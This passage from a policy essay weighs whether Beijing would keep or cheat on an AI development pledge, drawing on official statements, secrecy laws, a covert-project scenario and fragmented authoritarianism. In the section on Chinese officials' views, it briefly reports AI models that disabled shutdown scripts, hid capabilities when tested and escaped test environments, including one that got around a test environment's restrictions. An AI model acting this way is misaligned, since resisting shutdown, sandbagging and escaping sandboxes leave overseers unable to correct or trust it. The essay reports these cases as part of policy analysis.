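If the United States has stopped too, call the value of not building zero. If the United States goes ahead, not building means falling behind, which costs F. So China's leaders should prefer to stop when

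- p is above G ÷ (G + L), if the United States has stopped;
- p is above (G + F) ÷ (G + L), if it hasn't.

With invented values of 10 for the gain, 90 for the loss and 30 for the penalty of falling behind, the two thresholds are 10% and 40%. Leaders who put the risk above 40% would stop on their own, as Tegmark expects, and a treaty would add little. Leaders who put it below 10% would want to build the system even if the Americans had stopped, so any pledge they gave would be insincere. Leaders who put it between 10% and 40% would want to stop only if they believed the Americans had stopped too.

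A restraint pledge matters most in that middle range, where concern for regime security gives Chinese leaders a reason to keep it. As long as they trusted the United States to comply, they would think a secret project was not worth the risk. The calculation leaves out a lot, such as disagreement among the leaders and the chance that an American system escapes control and harms China too. But it shows that the argument depends on how dangerous the leadership thinks advanced AI is and how much falling behind would hurt China.

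### What Chinese officials say about control

The Politburo has held regular study sessions under Xi, at which an expert lectures the country's top leaders on one subject and Xi then gives a speech. Sessions in October 2018 and April 2025 covered AI. At the 2025 session, Xi said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

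Xi returned to the theme at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he called for laws and emergency systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also asked other countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, presumably a reference to American export controls.

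The most detailed official evidence is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee for cybersecurity writes under the CAC's guidance. It has gone through three editions, and the language about losing control has become stronger each time:

- In September 2024, the committee wrote that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. It said only that nobody could rule this out.
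- In September 2025, it added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence first, and it made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle covered threats to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).
- In September 2026, it described some of the danger as already visible. National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems and progress speeds up. The committee asks whether the pace and direction of this process might go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

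The 2026 edition also cites industry reports of models that kept working after being ordered to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Other models detected that they were being tested and hid their capabilities, and some broke out of their test environments into real outside systems to get better scores. A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, showed related behaviour in August when it got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported.

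This is good evidence that Chinese officials know the argument about losing control and take it seriously enough to publish it, but weaker evidence that they would give anything up because of it. The framework is guidance without legal force. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a yardstick that regulators can use to judge a company. The committee also opens its principles by calling the promotion of AI innovation and development the first priority, though it wants development and safety to have equal weight.

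China's security officials seem to have other dangers in mind. The day before the new framework came out, the CAC's journal published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main intelligence service and secret police. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) summarises the six risks Chen listed. The first was threats to political security from "hostile forces" who use AI to produce rumours and harmful information cheaply. The others were cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, American technology controls, the use of algorithms in governing society, and military AI. Most of these involve people or foreign governments using AI against China, and none, in Martin's summary, involves a Chinese model escaping human control.

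"Control" is ambiguous in these texts. When Xi told the Politburo that China needed an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, he meant one that foreigners couldn't cut off. That kind of control calls for more Chinese chips and faster development. So an official who promises "controllable" AI may mean AI that obeys people, or AI built on supply chains that Washington can't interrupt.

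### What Beijing limits and what it leaves alone

If concern for regime security makes the Party want to restrain AI, its existing regulations should show some sign of it. They do show that Beijing will burden developers to protect its hold on power. To register their chatbots, companies must test them for politically forbidden answers, and Baidu had to wait months before it could open Ernie Bot to the general public.

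Beijing has set no comparable limit on capability, and developers don't have to register a model, however large, if they keep it from the public. According to Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, the rules also don't cover changes a company makes to a model after releasing it, and many Chinese labs lack the compute for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability.

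The closest thing to a limit on capability is the guidelines that the CAC and other bodies issued in May 2026 for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Developers must be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. Wang sees this as part of a shift in Chinese regulation from what AI says to what it does. That shift brings regulators closer to the danger described in the regime-security argument. But a developer can still make its agents as capable as it likes if it believes it can stop them.

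Beijing's support for open-weight models is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of losing control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, change and run the model, and nobody can recall it. In the 2026 framework, National Technical Committee 260 points out that users may strip an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't update every copy. Yet in his Shanghai speech, Xi urged countries to encourage open source, and many of China's leading developers release their models this way. If the leadership mainly feared AI systems that nobody could recall, it would probably have restricted these releases by now.

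A defender of the regime-security argument could answer that today's models aren't dangerous enough to test it. Beijing may think the risk from an open model in 2026 is tiny and still plan to act when it grows. Its record in other fields fits that reading. It paused approvals of new nuclear plants after Fukushima. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, and the government halted his work within days. A court sent him to prison the following year, and the legislature later made implanting edited human embryos a crime.

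In both cases, Beijing acted firmly after a public accident or scandal. If it treats AI the same way, the best time to negotiate a pledge might be just after a serious incident that hasn't done irreversible damage. But an AI system capable of threatening Party rule might not cause a smaller accident first.

### AI as a source of power for the Party

The same concern for regime security could also lead the Party to speed up AI development. AI can help the police find critics in huge amounts of video and text, which makes organised opposition harder. It may raise economic growth, and the Party relies on rising living standards for much of its public support. It could also strengthen the armed forces against the United States. A leadership that cares only about staying in power might decide that having weaker AI than its rivals is the bigger danger.

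Official statements support this reading at least as well as they support restraint. At the 2025 study session, Xi warned about unprecedented risks from AI but also called on China to "win superiority" in it. In his article, which Cowhig (2026) translates in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen describes AI as a strategic industry and the main arena of technological competition, and security as the baseline that development has to respect. In his Shanghai speech, Xi valued China's core "smart economy" industries at 1 trillion yuan or more, and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability.

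The two motives leave some room for compromise, because China may not need the most powerful models to get what it wants. Since 2024 the government has promoted AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and public offices. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum: Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* argued that this emphasis explains why Beijing has worked to widen access to compute and data instead of concentrating its resources on a few chosen AGI companies. If most of the benefit comes from using ordinary models widely, China would lose less from a ceiling on the largest training runs. G in the earlier calculation would then be smaller, so a lower estimate of the risk would justify stopping.

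That argument would be weaker if the most advanced models sped up AI research itself, as the committee's warning about recursive self-improvement implies. The country that had them could then improve all its other models faster, and falling behind would be a bigger disadvantage. For a government that thinks it can stay in control, the warning is therefore also a reason to race.

Chinese AI development has slowed in places, though not at Beijing's request. Tencent said in November 2026 that its next-generation model would be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud computing business to grow more slowly over the coming year. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blamed American chip restrictions. Chinese officials have treated those restrictions as a threat to overcome. The 2026 framework lists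 export controls by "certain countries" among the risks to AI safety because they can interrupt the supply of chips and software.

### Beijing's answer to calls for a slower pace

In 2026, several proposals from the American AI industry gave Beijing a chance to show interest in restraint. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the industry. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown, which he said would require cooperation with China.

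Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as a disguised attempt to hold China back. A few days later, it quoted Chinese experts who saw no real difference between the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who didn't, since both wanted to contain China (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026).

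Amodei's terms would have been hard for any Chinese government to accept. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted to keep democracies as far ahead of autocracies as possible. A slowdown on those terms would have left China behind permanently. In the calculation above, China would bear much of F even if both countries kept their promises. Su said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, and that Beijing sees AI as a capability central to its sovereignty.

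The September exchange shows that Beijing rejects a slowdown that preserves an American lead. It leaves open how Beijing would respond to an offer of equal limits, which nobody with the authority to make one has put forward. The researcher Gabriel Wagner told The Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common on the risks than people might assume, and the new framework came out only two days after Amodei's essay. President Trump also played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that whoever wins AI, wins.

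The latest comments from Chinese experts are less encouraging, because they object to more than American terms. On 2 December Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He opposed restrictions that hinder AI development because of "one concern or another" and said regulation should concentrate on making systems trustworthy (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao advises the government and doesn't speak for it, but if the leadership privately wanted a ceiling on capability, one might expect its advisers to leave more room for one.

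### A pledge that Beijing wants to keep

Beijing could probably enforce a ceiling on its largest developers, at least while only a few companies can afford the clusters that large training runs need. It is much less certain that Beijing would want to. Its behaviour so far suggests that the leadership does not consider the risk of losing control serious enough to give up anything valuable.

Even if both claims were true, they would show only that Beijing could keep a pledge for as long as it wanted to. Suppose its leaders signed when they put the risk of losing control at 20%. With the invented numbers above, building the system would have an expected value of −10, so they would be glad to stop as long as the Americans did. Two years later, Chinese engineers report better methods for controlling advanced models, and the leaders' estimate falls to 5%. Building now has an expected value of +5,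 even if the Americans are still complying. The Party would have as much power over its companies as before, but it would now have a reason to use that power for a secret project. The Americans might have no warning, because nothing visible from outside would have changed.

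## The case that Party control makes cheating easier to hide

Some American analysts think Beijing would plan to cheat from the day it signed. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, put this most bluntly. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Their argument goes like this:

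1. In the United States, the law stands behind treaties, so American companies would more or less obey a limit on AI.
2. In China, politics comes before the law, and Party members would make sure that companies did not obey.
3. China is behind in AI models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down while it sped up.
4. China would therefore welcome a pledge and break it.

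Dodge and Hochberg's argument depends on Party control. They expect officials to make companies cheat, whatever the managers would prefer, while supporters of a pledge hope the same officials would make reluctant companies comply. They also doubt that inspectors could catch a breach, because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign without any visible change. They want Washington to keep chips away from China and develop AI as fast as it can.

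People who make this case often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that Beijing could hide a forbidden project, that it would, and that it is already hiding one. Dodge and Hochberg argue that Beijing could hide one and would. Other Americans have suggested that a big state project is already under way.

### How officials could keep a project secret

Officials could run a forbidden project with powers they already have:

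1. A few leaders decide, and the order travels through internal Party documents.
2. A laboratory picks the engineers, and security officials vet them and hold their passports.
3. Officials set aside Chinese-made chips, because an American supplier would have a record of its sales.
4. The engineers work in a data centre that has an ordinary purpose on paper, perhaps one that a state telecom company owns.
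5. The company that employs them keeps releasing weaker models that comply with the pledge.
6. Censors delete rumours, and prosecutors go after anyone who talks.

Fear of punishment could make a large difference to whether the secret holds. Suppose 3,000 people know enough to expose the project, and it runs for three years. If each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does so is

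1 − 0.9999^9,000 ≈ 59%.

If harsher penalties cut each person's chance of leaking to 1 in 100,000, the total chance of a leak falls to about 9%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out careless mistakes, hacking and satellites. But it shows why a government that can frighten its engineers can share a secret with many more of them at the same risk.

### The secrecy laws

American officials most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work, and to keep secret whatever they learn about it. Anyone who obstructs that work risks up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Critics of the law tend to overlook that this duty covers only intelligence work, and training a large general-purpose model isn't obviously that. An intelligence agency could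 get around that limit by, for example, asking a laboratory to build a hacking tool, which the laboratory could not realistically refuse to do.

The state secrets law, which the legislature revised in February 2024, would probably matter more. It covers science, technology and the economy as well as defence, and officials decide what counts as a secret. They could classify a training run, the number of chips it uses or the laboratory itself. Staff with access to secrets need permission to travel abroad, and for a period after leaving the job they can't freely take a new one or leave the country. The 2024 revision also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", information that isn't a state secret but could do some harm if it got out.

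Giving state secrets to foreigners normally brings five to ten years in prison under the criminal code, and the worst cases can bring a death sentence. In April 2025 state television reported that a court had sentenced Huang Yu, a former technician at a cryptography institute, to death for selling about 150,000 classified documents to a foreign spy agency. An engineer who wanted to expose a forbidden training run would know about cases like that.

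In 2023 the legislature also widened the counter-espionage law. Spying used to mean mainly the theft of state secrets and intelligence. It now also covers other documents, data and items "related to national security and interests", a phrase the law doesn't define. An employee who gave a foreign inspector a data centre's electricity records without permission might count as a spy, even if the records weren't classified. That year the authorities raided two consultancies, Mintz Group and Capvision, and questioned staff at a third, Bain. These companies help foreign clients check Chinese businesses by interviewing people and reading records, which are also obvious ways to check on a pledge.

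Other rules keep company data inside China. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from handing data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, and companies that want to send "important data" abroad must first pass a security review. In 2023 several Chinese database companies cut off foreign subscribers from some business records and academic papers. That May, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were alarmed that American think tanks were using open Chinese sources to trace the army's purchases of AI. Plenty of data remains public, including DeepSeek's ownership, which the business registry lists to a hundredth of a per cent.

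These laws show that Beijing has strong tools for secrecy. They are weak evidence of whether it would use them to break an AI pledge, since it wrote them for other purposes and enforces them every day. If Beijing meant to comply, it could write exceptions into them, as it has in effect done for the nuclear inspectors it lets into some civil plants. One early test of its sincerity would be whether it gave inspectors, and the employees who talk to them, written protection from prosecution.

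### A Soviet precedent and its limits

Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons organisation, is the best evidence that a one-party state can hide a large breach. It employed tens of thousands of people from the early 1970s. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a related military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but Moscow was able to deny the programme for about 15 years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and gave the first detailed inside account.

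An AI project would need much more visible equipment than a germ laboratory. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examined how the United States might build superintelligence in secure government-backed facilities, drawing on interviews with more than 100 specialists. All those asked agreed that such a project would use too much energy to hide from China. A Chinese project of the same size would probably be no easier to hide from American satellites. But a smaller one might be, since 10,000 H100s need 13 megawatts, which would not stand out much in an industrial city.

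The shortage of chips is another constraint. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans that puts Huawei's output of computing power at only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A large secret project would therefore have to take chips that Alibaba, Tencent and others badly want, and their models would suffer. But outsiders might notice the delays without guessing the reason. An analyst attributed the delay of Tencent's model to American export controls, but it would have looked much the same if officials had secretly diverted the chips.

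Beijing could probably hide the staff and paperwork of an AI project better than most governments. Its control over people helps much less in hiding the use of a gigawatt of electricity.

### Whether Beijing would want to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg write flatly that "Beijing intends to cheat". They infer this from China's interests, its trade record and the history of other countries, and cite no Chinese document, official or defector to support it.

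China's trade record gives mixed support to the argument that it enjoys the benefits of agreements while using state power to avoid the obligations, though many American companies would agree with that argument. When China has lost cases at the World Trade Organization, it has usually changed the rule at issue, but American officials complain that it often keeps the underlying policy in another form. A government that behaves this way might obey the letter of an AI pledge, for instance by respecting a limit on the size of single training runs while building many models just under that limit.

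Dodge and Hochberg's historical analogies don't quite support their argument. They point to Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, but acknowledge that the other countries knew about the breaches and lacked the will to respond, so secrecy had little to do with the failure to enforce the treaty. Germany was also a democracy when it began cheating, which shows that a state can cheat without a ruling party in every company. Its army opened a secret school for fighter pilots at Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union, in the mid-1920s, years before Hitler took power.

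The Soviet record is stronger evidence because Moscow broke more than one agreement. Besides running Biopreparat, it built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation six years later. In both cases it had judged the military benefit worth the risk of getting caught.

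China's own arms-control record would be a better guide than either country's, but it is less clear-cut. Harris and Harris point to China's nuclear build-up, which Chinese officials reportedly refuse to discuss or acknowledge. This is a good reason to expect secrecy about AI, but it isn't a case of cheating, because no treaty limits the number of China's warheads.

A sale of magnets in the 1990s is more revealing. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and a few years later the state-owned China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation sold about 5,000 ring magnets to a Pakistani nuclear-weapons laboratory, which could use them in machines for enriching uranium. Chinese officials told the US government that China's leaders hadn't known about the sale. The Clinton administration decided it lacked the evidence to contradict them, imposed no sanctions and accepted a new Chinese promise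 in May 1996. American intelligence had found the breach, but even though the state owned the company, it couldn't tell whether the company had evaded the government's controls or the government itself had cheated. A secret training run at Alibaba could leave the US government in the same position, with Chinese officials blaming the company and promising to punish it.

The lag that Dodge and Hochberg describe could also make cheating harder for China. They believe, as Anthropic does, that Chinese developers get much of their progress by training on the output of American models. If a pledge stopped American companies from releasing better models, Chinese engineers would have nothing new to copy. A secret project would then have to advance by itself, with fewer chips than the Americans have. China would still gain if the project succeeded, but it would be giving up one of its easiest ways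 of catching up.

The leadership's fear of advanced AI also matters, and recent evidence suggests that Dodge and Hochberg may underrate that fear. In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own opinion.

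Even a hidden facility would not prove that Beijing was cheating, because China might well hide a data centre that broke no rules to protect it from attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller lists concealment among the ways a country can protect its AGI facilities. China has some reason to fear an attack, since Harris and Harris, in a report whose details they partly blacked out, want the United States to "actively delay" Chinese progress towards superintelligence by any means necessary.

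For similar reasons, China's leaders might intend to keep a pledge and still reject the inspections that would show they were keeping it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same RAND collection that civilian and military AI are often so alike that monitoring one would expose the other, along with many commercial secrets.

It is therefore plausible that Beijing, like most great powers, would cheat if it thought the advantage would be decisive and the chance of getting caught was low. Party control makes a decision to cheat easier to carry out, but nobody has produced evidence that the leadership has made one.

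### American claims about a Chinese AGI project

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI before anyone else. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

The commission's report contains very little to support him. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* pointed out that the few mentions of AGI in its 793 pages are all in the passages recommending that America race to build it. The chapter on technology, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), refers to "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced models, but the word "ostensibly" only hints that the state is in charge of the private ones.

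Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, explained the reasoning in an interview with Axios (2025). He said AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed", so it was critical for the United States to get there first. He was inferring this from what AI companies in general are trying to do, which might be right but isn't evidence of what Beijing has ordered.

Two months later, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2025), a Washington think tank, made a more careful claim in its memo on AGI. It judged that the United States led in model performance, but that the Party's system was "more organized to pursue AGI" in ambition, adoption and infrastructure. This claim describes an open national effort and does not address a secret one.

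Harris and Harris offer the most specific evidence. They argue that China may already have made its "first decisive move" towards a nationally coordinated superintelligence strategy, citing a huge investment and the treatment of DeepSeek's staff.

The investment is 1 trillion yuan for AI, announced in January 2025, which they put at $275 billion after adjusting for lower prices in China. Their source is the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, which planned to provide that much financing over five years to companies throughout the AI supply chain. At the market exchange rate it comes to

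1 trillion yuan ÷ 7.3 ÷ 5 years ≈ $27 billion a year.

Harris and Harris themselves expected the big American cloud companies to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Adjusting for Chinese prices makes sense for wages and buildings, but much less for advanced chips, which are if anything more expensive in China. A bank funding a secret project would also probably not announce the loans on its website.

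Besides the DeepSeek employees who had to hand in their passports, Harris and Harris cite reports that local governments phoned headhunters and told them to stop recruiting the company's staff, and that investors who wanted to meet the company first had to go through the Party committee of Zhejiang province. If the reports are accurate, they are direct evidence that officials regarded DeepSeek as a strategic asset and were prepared to protect it. But DeepSeek was publishing its models for anyone to download, so this is odd evidence for a covert programme.

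Harris and Harris also suggest a warning sign. They expect that if China were building its own giant clusters, American data centres would wait longer for Chinese generators and transformers, because factories would quietly send the equipment elsewhere. They add that the delays would look like mundane supply problems. Since ordinary shortages would cause the same delays, the sign is almost useless.

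Witnesses before Congress have mostly described China's open ambitions. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the Party was "mobilizing vast national resources" to catch up in AI (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). The evidence he cited was all public: Xi's admission that China lacked key technologies, the more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity that China added in 2024, and the policy of passing commercial AI to the armed forces. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and was asking for tighter limits on selling them chips, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome as well as a security argument.

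*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a Chinese AGI project. In the scenario, China's leaders commit fully to AI in mid-2026. They bring the country's best researchers together around an invented company called DeepCent and build a guarded "Centralized Development Zone" next to the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The group ends up with almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone.

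The scenario is useful for thinking about how Beijing might centralise AI development, but it isn't evidence that Beijing has done so. Even in the story, the project breaks no treaty, and American officials know enough about China's data centres to plan attacks on them. The scenario's date has also passed, and in June 2026 the real DeepSeek was selling non-voting shares to Tencent and a battery maker.

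Repetition has also made claims of this kind seem more credible. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a race to AGI to a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations who shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Obsolete compares this idea to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens. The comparison is a good reason to ask for evidence, but neither it nor the Biopreparat case shows whether the current fears are justified.

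### State AI work on the public record

The Chinese state supports research aimed at AGI fairly openly. The 2017 national AI plan set the goal of leading the world by 2030 and called for a "first-mover advantage". *China's Advanced AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interprets this as a bid for an ever-widening lead, because AI might eventually help to build better versions of itself. That interpretation goes somewhat beyond the plan's other targets. One of them, a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, suggests an ambitious industrial policy more than an all-out race to superintelligence.

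Sources disagree on whether official Chinese documents mention AGI at all. According to an article in China-US Focus, a Hong Kong website, China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept. But in April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot, so the statement can be read to support either side.

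Two state-backed projects are explicit about their aim:

- The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 with support from the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, describes it as a flagship of the state's pursuit of AGI.
- In Wuhan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local high-tech zone are testing AI that learns by interacting with its surroundings, with plans to extend the project nationwide. It has attracted almost no attention abroad, according to CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development*.

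Neither the institute's goal nor the work in Wuhan is secret. The institute puts the goal in its name, and CSET learned about Wuhan by reading Chinese-language sources. But Wuhan shows that state-funded AGI research can go unnoticed even when nobody has tried to conceal it, if foreign analysts look only at chatbots and chip counts.

Companies are just as open about their goals. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Outsiders learn much less about what happens inside the labs. Anthropic reports that as of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and that some now keep their best models to themselves.

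The armed forces are eager to buy commercial AI. Xi made military–civil fusion a national strategy in the mid-2010s. Under it, the armed forces draw on commercial technology and civilian research, and companies can compete for military contracts. CSET researchers studied nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024 and found that many winners were fairly young private companies rather than traditional state arms manufacturers. Anthropic writes that the army is buying systems based on DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and its suppliers.

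This is good evidence that the army uses DeepSeek's models, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek works for the army, because anyone can download the models and a military contractor can build on them without asking. However, the same American official alleged that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, but gave few details in public. The US government said it blacklisted Z.ai because the company was advancing China's military modernisation.

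Military ties matter for a pledge even if every current contract is harmless. An army laboratory is a natural place for a forbidden project because its staff already work under secrecy rules and few governments would let foreign inspectors in. Military–civil fusion would also let the laboratory easily recruit civilian engineers and borrow commercial data centres. That makes a secret project easier to start, but it doesn't mean one exists.

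### What China specialists and intelligence agencies report

Most China specialists who have looked for a central AGI programme haven't found one. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of an escalating race to AGI powerful but misleading. It contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence, and finds "no signs of a major investment" in a Manhattan-style project. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told Congress in April 2026 that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but that policymakers and most of the industry care more about efficient models, wide adoption, and physical uses such as robots.

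The physicist Steve Hsu met investors, officials and researchers on a trip to China in 2024. The essayist Gwern summarised his account in a comment that Obsolete republished. Hsu reported that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project for AI because people in China were confident they could catch up a few years after the Americans, and that nobody wanted to spend a billion dollars on one training run without explicit support from the very top. Hsu also thought Chinese scientists were extremely good at following up on other people's breakthroughs once the government gave them a clear target. So even if he was right about 2024, a large programme could start quickly after an order from Xi.

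His account also predates DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and official interest in AGI has grown since then. Johnson believes AGI is now a top-priority project within the Party's increasingly centralised planning system. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a more recent study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes a position between the two camps. It argues that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't yet the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

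The disagreement is mostly about how much Beijing wants AGI. Johnson's evidence of state support includes a Politburo study session and a publicly launched institute. If he is right, China has an open AGI strategy, and the specialists who doubt it have misjudged its importance. That would strengthen the case that Beijing would be tempted to cheat on a pledge, but it would not show that Beijing has hidden anything so far.

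American intelligence agencies might know more, but what they have published in 2026 doesn't settle the question. In March, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and named China as "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). That description could be true even if all of China's AI work were public.

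In November, two committees of the House of Representatives published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. Its five main findings cover American companies' growing use of these models, the reasons for it, the copying of American systems, Beijing's support for open models, and security risks, but not a secret AGI project. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists an annex on Z.ai and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force, as well as a classified one. The classified annex could contain almost anything, so its existence shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

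How reassuring is it that nobody has found a project? That depends on how likely people were to find one. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that China is running a secret AGI project. If open sources would reveal such a project half the time, a fruitless search should lower the estimate to

(0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 5%.

If they would reveal it only one time in ten, the estimate falls only slightly, to about 9%. The secrecy laws bring China closer to the second case. They make the specialists' failure to find anything less informative, but they can't make it evidence that something is there.

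Smaller projects are also easier to hide. The specialists were looking for a national programme with a budget and a place in the Party's plans, and a programme that size would be hard to hide for long. They could easily have missed an army laboratory with a few thousand chips and a few hundred engineers. Such a laboratory wouldn't be cheating today, since China has promised nothing. But if it existed when a pledge came into force, Beijing could break the pledge by failing to declare it.

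## The case that Beijing controls its companies less than both sides assume

People who trust Beijing to enforce a pledge and people who expect it to cheat both assume that orders from the top reach the labs unchanged. Specialists in Chinese politics have doubted this since at least 1988, when Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg published a study of how China planned energy projects such as the Three Gorges Dam. They found ministries, provinces and state companies bargaining over each decision and then over how to carry it out. Political scientists call this "fragmented authoritarianism".

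The ranking of officials is one reason the central government has less control over companies than both sides assume. A ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order, and their disputes go up to leaders who have little time for them. The Party secretaries of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong usually sit on the Politburo, which puts them above the ministers who would enforce a limit on compute. Six of the eight main AI developers are headquartered in those three places.

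### Why local officials protect companies

Beijing makes rules for companies but relies on local officials to apply them. Those officials know more than Beijing about what is happening locally, and their interests differ because they depend on the companies for taxes and jobs. Economists would call this a principal–agent problem. The Party has long given economic growth more weight than other results when deciding which officials to promote, according to *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, a study of environmental inspections.

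An official gains from protecting a company that breaks the rules if

B > q × P,

where B is the benefit to the official, q is the chance that Beijing finds out and P is the cost of the punishment. Beijing can raise P with a new law. Raising q is harder, because the reports that would reveal a breach come from the same officials.

### False readings in the war on smog

The air-pollution campaign of 2013–17 is the best-documented example. In September 2013 the State Council told Beijing, Tianjin and the surrounding province of Hebei to cut fine-particle pollution by about a quarter by 2017. Local officials had to deliver cleaner air as well as growth, and many reported less pollution than there was.

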